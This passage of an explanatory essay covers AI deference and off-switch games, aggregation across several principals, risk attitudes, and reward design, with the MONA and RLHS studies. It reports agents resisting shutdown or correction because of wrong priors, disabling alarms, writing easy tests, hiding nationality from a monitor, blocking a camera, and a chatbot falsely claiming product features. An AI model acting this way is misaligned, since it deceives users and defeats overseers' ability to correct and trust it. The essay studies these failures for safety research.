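- carry out the act at once, bypassing the human, for a value of U;
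- switch itself off, for a value of 0;
- propose the act and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the agent off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always allows good acts and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the agent's other options. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even an agent that is 99 per cent sure the act is good should wait, because the human will stop the act only if it is bad. They compare this result to the theorem about free information, since the agent learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

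Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. To study the trade-off, they suppose that the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the agent's best other option is then

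Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s measures how sharply the human's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. More uncertainty about U favours waiting. A strong opinion about U, or a human who overrules the agent more or less at random, favours going ahead or switching off.

A case with two possible values makes it easier to see whose beliefs matter. Suppose the act is worth either +10 or −8, and the human makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time in either case. If p is the agent's credence that the act is good, then

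acting is worth 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

deferring is worth 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 8(1 − p) = 9.8p − 0.8.

| Credence that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.08 |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 8.51 |

The two options are equally good when p is about 0.88. Suppose the designer's credence is 0.6 and the agent's is 0.95. The agent acts without asking and expects to gain 0.59 by doing so, while the designer expects a loss of 2.28. They want the same thing for the human and agree about how often the human errs, so they disagree only because their credences about the act differ.

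The overconfident agent sees no point in giving the human the chance to refuse, because it would treat a refusal as probably a mistake. A refusal would lower its probability that the act is good only from 0.95 to about 0.68, and acting would still be worth +4.2. For an agent that starts at 0.6, a refusal would lower the probability to about 0.14, and acting would then be worth −5.4. If the human never made mistakes, even the overconfident agent would defer, since deferring would be worth 9.5 to it and acting 9.1.

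A designer might respond by making the agent less sure of itself, but that also has a downside. If the evidence supports 0.95 but the designer has built the agent to stay at 0.6, the agent will keep asking and lose 0.59 each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who can adjust how uncertain the agent is. The agent was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew faster when it had more acts to choose from.

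They also point out that the human is the agent's only source of information in this model. With another source, the agent might prefer to disable the switch, find out the answer and then decide. In the example, an agent with a credence of 0.6 would expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 from doing this if it could learn the truth for certain, compared with 5.08 from deferring. The human also doesn't always know everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) found that when an agent has private information, the best joint strategy can involve avoiding shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

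### Which decisions to hand over

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work on language-model agents, notes that the value of deferring also depends on how well the person taking over will do, so handing over the decisions an agent is least sure about isn't the best rule. Suppose that for an especially obscure kind of patch the human errs 40 per cent of the time. At a credence of 0.6, deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 8 × 0.4 = 2.32, which is less than the 2.8 from acting. The agent may be just as sure about these patches as about others that it should hand over.

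Timing also matters, because the survey notes that deferring can recover the most before the agent has committed itself, and less as side effects build up. Even a well-calibrated warning is of little use if it reaches the human after the servers have gone down. Waiting may show whether the agent needs help, but the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime.

### Obedience and a wrong model of the human

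An agent that always obeys can do no better than the people giving it orders, who sometimes make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this in a model where a human gives a long series of orders and a robot uses them to infer what the human wants. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the human is correct and the human sometimes errs, an ideal robot will sometimes disobey and will do better than one that always obeys. For instance, if a manager has rejected fifty patches that would expose customer data and then approves a fifty-first by accident, the robot could recognize the mistake.

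The result depends on the robot having the right model. In the simulations, the human chose among ten options described by ten features, and the robot sometimes had the wrong list of features. A robot whose list was missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose list included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right list, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

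Suppose the patch agent's model of the company includes uptime but lacks a feature for privacy. If the manager rejects a reliable patch because it exposes customer data, the agent can't explain the order with its model. It will attribute the order to human error and may install the patch. More such orders won't correct the agent, because its model can't represent the reason for them.

The robot could also be wrong about how often the human errs. The ideal Bayesian robot's actions could change with the error rate it assumed. A cruder robot, which ignored its prior and chose the preferences that best fitted the orders so far, was safer because it took the same actions whatever rate it assumed. This guarantee covers only humans whose mistakes follow the pattern in the model, where serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people don't really behave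 that way.

The cruder method also lets the robot detect when its model is missing something. When the robot has seen only one order, some set of preferences will nearly always explain it, so the robot should nearly always choose to obey. Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether it would have chosen to obey each one on its own. If it often wouldn't have, its model was probably missing a feature, and it kept obeying. This improved results when features were missing, without worsening them otherwise. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should for now make them err on the side of obedience.

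### Can uncertainty guarantee deference?

Some researchers have hoped for more than a tendency to defer. According to Neth, Stuart Russell calls the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems" and regards the result about perfect humans as an important step towards "provably beneficial" AI. Neth argues that the proof of that result needs assumptions that real agents may not meet.

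One condition is that the agent values information. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Some designers may want these features, since many people are cautious in the same way. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximizer can have reason to refuse information if it isn't certain that it will update correctly. Neth thinks advanced agents will have such doubts, because exact updating is computationally very hard and any physical system can malfunction.

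Neth's other argument shows that an agent might not defer even if it values information. It uses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she would benefit and so approve, and her average benefit would then be 45.

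If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, because she misspeaks or isn't honest with herself, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

That falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. By Good's theorem, Rob would still be willing to hear what Alice thinks, but deferring means being bound by her answer. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would book regardless of what she said, so her answer would be worth nothing to it and obeying her would leave it worse off in expectation.

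One could reply that Rob is right not to defer if Alice's refusals are usually mistakes. Neth agrees, when Rob's prior is reasonable. Rob would also lose little by asking in that case, since at a 2 per cent error rate asking is worth 39.68, only 0.32 less than booking.

Problems arise when the prior is wrong. Suppose the designer thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, the range in Russell's original version. By the designer's credences, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth about 17.5, even with the same 2 per cent error rate. Rob books without asking, which the designer expects to be worth about 7.5 less than asking.

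I think this is Neth's strongest point. Making the agent uncertain about what people want was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the right reward function. But if people can make mistakes, whether the agent defers depends on its prior over their preferences, which may be just as hard to get right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar criticism by Ryan Carey, who argued that an agent with a wrong prior about human values or rationality may resist correction even though its designers gave it the goal of helping.

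Neth accepts that agents might still defer most of the time, but he sees a substantial probability that they will sometimes fail to, because people often send misleading signals about what they want. A single failure could be disastrous if the act is irreversible. His example, also from Russell, is an agent that is confident in its plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, although the plan will turn the sky permanently orange.

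A designer who doesn't trust the agent's prior can require it to ask before acting. In the example with values of +10 and −8, suppose the designer isn't sure whether the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 or the agent's 0.95. Requiring the agent to ask gains 2.28 if 0.6 is right and loses 0.59 if 0.95 is right. The designer should let the agent act without asking only if the designer is at least 79 per cent sure that the agent's figure is right.

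## Acting for people who hold different beliefs

So far the patch agent has had one principal, the company that runs the servers, and we have considered only one designer's prior. But two people or organisations can build or buy an agent together, and they may disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how much such an agent should prioritize each of them over time. Critch and Russell (2017) give a later version of that paper's result in *Servant of Many Masters*.

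In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake nobody has seen yet. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

### Shifting priority towards the better predictor

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. Whether a policy is better depends on whose probabilities are used, and Critch uses each principal's own. Always splitting the cake is worth 20 to each of them. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own credences, and Bob also expects 27 by his. Both prefer this policy, so always splitting isn't Pareto optimal.

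Critch proves what every Pareto-optimal policy must look like:

1. Each policy gives a pair of expected utilities, Alice's by her credences and Bob's by his. The robot can also choose between two policies at random before it starts, so it can achieve any average of two pairs that it can achieve separately. The set of achievable pairs is therefore convex, which means that its outer edge has no dents.
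2. Every point on the outer edge of a convex set is the highest point for some weighting of the two quantities. So for each Pareto-optimal policy there are weights w_A and w_B, adding up to 1, for which the policy maximizes w_A × E_A[U_A] + w_B × E_B[U_B]. Here E_A[U_A] is Alice's utility averaged over her own credences, and E_B[U_B] is the same for Bob.
3. Now treat the weights as probabilities. Imagine a hidden coin toss at the start. With probability w_A, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's payoff is Alice's utility. Otherwise the world works as Bob believes and the payoff is Bob's utility. The expected payoff in this imaginary problem is exactly the sum in step 2, so a Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for a single, ordinary decision problem.
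4. In an ordinary decision problem, the best policy takes the act with the highest expected payoff given everything observed so far. The robot's observations are evidence about the hidden toss, so it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

After observing o, the robot therefore chooses the act a that maximizes

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[U_A | o, a] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[U_B | o, a],

where P_A(o) is the probability that Alice's prior gave to what the robot has observed, given the robot's own earlier acts. The robot has to judge Alice's interests by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's. It also has to give more priority to whichever of them had the prior that better predicted its observations.

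Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake.

Ordinary events can shift the weights a lot. Suppose two companies share the patch agent with equal starting weights. The first is sure that 5 per cent of patches are faulty, and the second is sure that 25 per cent are. The probability that the next ten patches are all sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, under the first company's prior and 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06, under the second's. If all ten are sound, the weights become about 0.91 and 0.09. These weights apply to everything the agent does, including decisions unrelated to patches, such as whose work to run first when the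 servers are busy.

Ordinary Bayesian updating would also make the agent rely more on the first company's predictions, but Critch's agent gives more weight to that company's wishes too. This makes sense if we think of the policy as settling a bet. Alice and Bob have in effect staked their shares of the cake on its colour, because each expects to win. If the agent could settle a further bet that both would accept, its policy isn't Pareto optimal.

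### Will the loser keep to the agreement?

When the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing. The policy was good by his prior, but he now knows the colour, and splitting the cake would be worth 20 to him. He is in much the same position as the agent that Omega asks for $100 after the coin came up tails. The fact that any division better for Bob would be worse for Alice doesn't give him a reason to accept this one.

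Critch and Russell acknowledge that the result can help negotiations only if the principals are still willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets. They also point out that people usually keep some control over a system after building it. If Bob can switch the robot off when he sees a red cake, Alice can't count on her 27.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's credences and still disagree. If Bob has seen a photograph of the cake, Alice should treat his confidence as evidence. If she trusted him completely about cakes, she would let him decide. Critch suggests she might offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for what he knows.

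The theorem also gives them no reason to be honest. Suppose Bob claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is now 0.45 to 0.25, and splitting scores highest. If it is green, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.25, and Bob gets the whole cake. By his real credences, the lie raises Bob's expectation from 27 to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. Alice's expectation falls to 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than she would get from always splitting. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that a full theory of negotiation would have to solve.

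### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual starting point for combining people's interests is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used it to defend utilitarianism. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, suppose that each individual and a social planner all have utility functions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

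u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b.

Harsanyi's individuals all face the same lotteries, so they agree on how likely each outcome is. When people disagree about this, an agent that maximizes a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can miss policies that everyone prefers. Let r be Alice's fixed weight. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it if r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these acts tie, but even if the robot uses the colour to break the tie, either Alice or Bob still expects no more than 20. So no fixed weight lets both of them expect 27.

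If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, each observation would multiply both weights by the same factor, so their relative priority would never change. In that case, Critch's theorem reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

Neither theorem determines the starting weights. Even a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, but Bob wouldn't agree to it because he could do better by walking away. So Alice and Bob still have to bargain over the weights.

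### People who agree because their beliefs conflict

Critch's argument for the bet is that Alice and Bob both want it. But they want it only because they disagree about the cake, and some theorists doubt that such agreement should count. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the Pareto principle treats agreement for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity, the same as agreement for shared reasons. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

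Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel. Two gentlemen can fight at dawn or back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If a man's credence that he will win is p, fighting is worth

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

to him, which is positive only when p is above 5/6. Each of them is at least 85 per cent sure of winning, so both want to fight. If they agreed on the odds, at least one would back down, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 1. Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that the duel should not take place, only that society can't justify it by pointing out that both men want it.

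The cake is a milder version of the same case. If p is any shared probability that the cake is red, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, for a total of 30, compared with 40 for splitting.

Alice and Bob could reply that the cake is theirs to bet. That is a good reply for a cake, but it is weaker if the principals are two countries that share a military system, because their citizens also have to live with the result.

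Gilboa and colleagues propose a restricted Pareto condition, which requires a group to follow a unanimous preference only if all its members assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of the options. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. Earlier work, including Mongin's, had shown that if the group must follow every unanimous preference, no such combination is possible unless one member is a dictator.

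A robot built on this principle, with equal weights, would have a credence of 0.5 that the cake was red. It would value the bet at 15 for each of them, so it would split the cake instead. After seeing a red cake, it would put a weight of 0.9 on Alice's model of the world and 0.1 on Bob's, as Critch's robot does. But it would use those weights only for prediction, and Bob's wishes would count as much as before. The drawback is that before seeing the cake, Alice and Bob would both want to replace this robot with Critch's.

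Agreement on the probabilities can also be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition can require a group to follow a unanimous preference that its members would all abandon if they pooled their private information. Suppose two engineers start with a credence of 0.02 that a patch is faulty. Each runs a different, independent test, which raises that engineer's credence to 0.08. Both credences are below the break-even point of 0.1, so both engineers want to install the patch. If they combined their results, they would put the probability of a fault at about 0.27, and both would want to wait.

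### Verdicts that hold under every mixture of beliefs

Somebody who averages people's credences must decide how much weight to give each person's. A group can avoid that decision by keeping a set of credences instead of a single average. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a theorem by Danan and colleagues in which every credence in the group's set must be a weighted average of credences its members hold.

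Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, use such a set to judge outcomes. Their belief-neutral criterion counts every mixture of the parties' beliefs as reasonable, and accepts a verdict only if it holds under all of them. For two people these mixtures are

h × P_A + (1 − h) × P_B, for every h from 0 to 1.

Their main example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Joe was 90 per cent sure that the filling was natural, and Bob was 90 per cent sure that it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each man expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. By Joe's credences, though, Bob would lose $85 on average. Whatever was in the pillow, the two men together would lose the $50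 spent on replacing it, because the $100 only moves from one to the other.

The cake bet also fails this test. If Alice's and Bob's utilities count equally, the bet is worth 30 in total under every mixture, while splitting the cake is worth 40. A second version of the criterion doesn't use fixed weights on people's utilities. It counts a policy as inefficient if, for every mixture, some alternative is better for one person and no worse for the other when both people's results are judged by that mixture. By Alice's credences, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise split it, which is worth 27 to Alice and 6 to Bob. A similar alternative exists under every other mixture, so the bet is inefficient by any credence the principals could share, even though it is Pareto optimal by their own credences.

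The criterion doesn't always rule out betting. If half a cake were worth 15 instead of 20, the bet and the split would each be worth 30 in total, and neither would rank above the other.

The criterion often fails to rank the two acts. In another version of the story, Bob thinks the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow brings a benefit of $100. Cutting it open is then worth $85 by Bob's credences and −$35 by Joe's. Likewise, installing the patch is worthwhile by the agent's credence but not by its designer's. When the criterion doesn't rank the options, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner not to intervene in the market. An agent can't follow that advice as easily, because waiting for the human check is one of the two acts in dispute.

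Facts that everyone accepts can narrow the set of reasonable beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe drivers who all know the average accident rate but don't wear seat belts, because each thinks accidents happen to other people. They count a mixture of the drivers' beliefs as reasonable only if it matches the agreed average. Suppose 100 companies use the patch agent. They all accept that 15 per cent of patches across the group cause an outage, but each thinks its own rate is 5 per cent. Each company would choose to install. But under any beliefs that fit the agreed average, installing one patch at each company gains 100 × 10 and loses 15 × 100, for a total value of −500.

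The criterion can't detect a mistake that everyone shares, because the truth may then lie outside all the mixtures of their beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume that the planner knows somebody's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, and they set aside people who disagree only because they started from different priors. Critch's principals may disagree for exactly that reason. If Savage was right that reasonable people can differ on the same evidence, Alice and Bob may both be reasonable. That would weaken the justification for overruling them, although they still can't both be right about how often cakes are red.

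### Does the agent stand in for its user or its designer?

With many agents, unlike those discussed so far, it isn't clear who the principals are. A self-driving car might act for its owner, who would otherwise be driving, or for the manufacturer or regulator, who determines how thousands of cars behave. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem. She argues that whom an agent acts for affects how much risk it should take, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

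In Thoma's main example, an artificial rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved is higher at the second, 1.5 against 1. But Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

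Now suppose a designer has to make a hundred such choices at once, all independent and all decided the same way. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at less than 0.5 per cent. The first option now seems far too cautious. In another of her cases, a car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. Some drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill about 300 people on average, and changing lanes about 200.

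The cautious rescuer accepts the 50 per cent figure. Thoma is discussing an attitude to risk, which is separate from credence and from how much the rescuer values each life. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can represent this attitude. It multiplies a possible gain by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. If the function is p², a 50 per cent chance of saving three lives is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, less than the one life saved at the first accident, so the agent chooses the first. If the agent instead applies the same function once to the total from a hundred emergencies, always choosing the second accident is worth about 141 lives, against 100 for always choosing the first. The agent's preference changes because it considers the choices together, even though its credences and attitude to risk stay the same.

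An evaluator can easily confuse caution with a mistaken belief. An agent that simply maximized the expected number of lives saved would choose the first accident only if it put the probability of success at the second below 1/3. An evaluator who assumed that the rescue centre worked this way would conclude that it had underestimated its chances. As with the patch agent, giving the centre the correct probability would show which explanation was right, because a centre that was merely cautious would still choose the first accident.

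Thoma's argument from large numbers depends on how big the advantage in expected value is. If the chance of saving three people were 34 per cent, the second accident would still have the higher expected value, at 1.02 lives. But across a hundred choices, it would have almost an even chance of saving fewer people than the first. The designer would have to settle tens of thousands of choices before the second was almost certain to save more people.

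The argument also works only if the hundred choices are independent given what the designer knows. Suppose the designer thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 80 per cent in every emergency or 20 per cent in every emergency. For any single choice, the designer's credence in success is still 0.5. But a hundred choices will save either about 240 people or about 60, so always choosing the second accident has roughly an even chance of doing worse. Any error in the designer's estimate is the same every time, so repeating the choice doesn't average it out the way it averages out luck.

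Designers usually build agents to maximize the expected value of some objective. Thoma points out that this makes the agents neutral about risk, which amounts to treating them as proxies for the designer. In favour of the user, she notes that reasonable people differ about risk and that users have to live with what their agents do. A user whose rescue centre saved nobody, when it could have saved one person for certain, may feel responsible for a choice they would never have made. But letting every agent be cautious in Thoma's examples would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall, which favours the designer. She doesn't think either answer is right in every case. Designers and users can't avoid the problem by sharing responsibility, because someone still has to program the agent one way or the other.

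Thoma suggests that agents should have adjustable risk settings if they are to act for their users. Such a setting should change only how the agent weighs bad outcomes, not its probabilities. But a driver may choose a risk-tolerant setting because they believe that accidents happen only to other people. The car would then be acting on the driver's false belief, even though its own probabilities were correct.

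## Whose beliefs enter the training signal

People's beliefs enter during training, long before a driver picks a risk setting in a finished car. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets an agent try different acts, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the agent to make higher-reward acts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the agent's answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and that model's scores serve as the agent's rewards. Assigning a reward means evaluating a decision, so it also requires somebody's probabilities.

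### Three ways to reward an installation

Suppose the company trains the patch agent with the usual payoffs of +10, −90 and 0. It could reward an installation in three ways:

- An outcome reward is +10 or −90, depending on whether the patch was in fact faulty.
- A forecast reward is the value that an overseer expects from the installation beforehand. If the overseer's credence in a fault is p, the reward is 10 − 100p.
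- A hindsight reward is the value that the overseer gives the installation after watching the servers for a day, or after watching a simulation of that day.

The table gives the average reward for installing four kinds of patch, and what the agent would learn to do.

| Kind of patch | True fault rate | Outcome reward | Forecast reward | Hindsight reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar supplier | 0.05 | +5, install | +5, install | +5, install |
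| New supplier | 0.05 | +5, install | −5, wait | +5, install |
| Slow faults | 0.20 | −10, wait | −10, wait | +5, install |
| Oversold by the agent | 0.25 | −15, wait | +8, install | −15, wait |

The overseer distrusts the new supplier and puts the chance of a fault at 0.15, so the agent learns to refuse good patches. With slow faults, the overseer knows that a fifth of the patches are faulty, but only a quarter of the faults cause an outage on the first day, so the overseer sees 5 outages in 100 installations and rewards the agent for bad installations. In the last row, the agent has described the patches as thoroughly tested, which lowers the overseer's estimate of the chance of a fault to 0.02.

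The outcome reward is right every time only because the example assumes that the company records every outage and trains the agent on a typical mix of patches. A real company may not trace a late outage to the patch that caused it, and the agent may be able to interfere with the records.

A simulated hindsight reward depends on the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator makes the new supplier's patches fail 15 per cent of the time, installing them earns an average reward of −5, as it does under the overseer's forecast. But the agent's arguments can't lower the simulated failure rate if the simulator never receives them as input.

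### When the overseer's calculation prevails

An approval-directed agent works out which act will get the highest score from its overseer, and chooses that act. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows and scores acts by their expected value. But one of them may calculate expected value by causal decision theory and the other by evidential decision theory. Oesterheld asks when the overseer's calculation determines what the agent does and when the agent's own calculation does.

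The two methods give different answers in Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time put the million in only if it predicted that the agent would take the closed box alone. By the evidential method, taking the closed box alone is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000. By the causal method, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

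If the overseer counts the money afterwards and uses the total as the reward, the overseer has nothing left to estimate, and the agent's own decision method determines its choice. An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent chooses. An evidential overseer gives 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because doing so causes the higher score. A causal overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there gives 500,000 points for one box and 501,000 for both, so either kind of agent takes both.

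Oesterheld's proof covers only single decisions and not an agent and an overseer with different priors, but the patch decision works in much the same way. If the company scores installations by its own credence of 0.15, an agent that knows this expects −5 for installing and waits, whatever it believes about the patch. If the company scores outcomes, an agent with a credence of 0.02 expects +8 and installs. More training will then correct the agent if outages are more common than it thought.

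Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's method to govern such choices should have the overseer assign the reward before seeing the results. This will make the reward less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning.

### MONA: rewarding what an overseer expects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have another reason to keep results out of the reward. They worry that an agent will find a plan that earns high rewards in a way its overseers don't understand and wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the discounted total of all the rewards, so an early act gets credit for every later reward it makes possible, deserved or not. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each act only on

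immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the act will help later. The overseer can make this forecast in almost any way, but must not use what the act in fact led to.

Suppose the patch agent can switch off the outage alarm before deciding on a patch with a fault rate of 0.25. With the alarm on, installing earns −15 on average. With the alarm off, the company records every installation as a success and rewards it with +10. The overseer sees no use in switching off the alarm and gives that act −1. Under ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, switching the alarm off and installing earns −1 + 10 = +9, while leaving it on and waiting earns 0, so the agent learns to disable the alarm. Under MONA, the first act earns only its immediate reward, which is −1 for switching the alarm off and 0 for leaving it on, so the agent leaves it on even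 if the overseer never thought of the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in how many steps they looked ahead.

In one setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. In ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to very easy tests and high rewards, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA earned lower rewards but produced better code. The setting was rather artificial because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

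In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. In the researchers' invented data, the applicant's cash flow matched the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In five runs, ordinary training produced scores that the model could not have reached without using nationality, yet the monitor rarely penalized it. The model had learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. When the researchers changed the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as high as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made little difference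 to its performance.

The third was a simple grid world in which the agent had to push a block into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view and collect the reward twice. MONA prevented this. The researchers also added errors to the overseer's forecasts. When the forecasts were poor, the agent had to look more steps ahead to finish the task, but some settings still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

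The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its rewrites.

Better forecasts can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. The traders would have accurate credences about the reward rather than about what the overseer wants.

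MONA also has drawbacks. An agent that needs its overseer's approval would be unlikely to learn a good move that looks bad to the overseer, such as the one the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. Good forecasts also take work. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful annotation. And MONA can't stop an agent from earning undeserved approval with a single act, such as telling the overseer what they want to hear.

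### RLHS: asking again after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to value a conversation between a customer and a shopping chatbot. The foresight value is the customer's expected utility, calculated with the beliefs the customer holds when the conversation ends. The hindsight value instead uses the probabilities of a "world model", which simulates what happens next and need not take the conversation as input. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic.

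Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects feedback only after simulating the consequences. In the main experiment, the chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer didn't. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and gave the feedback. Utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

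The results for a chatbot built on Llama 2 7B were as follows, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the customer gave feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After a simulation by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect ratings but left customers worse off than if it had sold them nothing. In one conversation, it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback truthfully said that none of the products had it.

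The last row of the table tests whether the simulator has to be accurate. The smaller simulator was less accurate but still produced most of the improvement. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do little harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. But a chatbot might still learn to recommend whatever products its simulator overrates.

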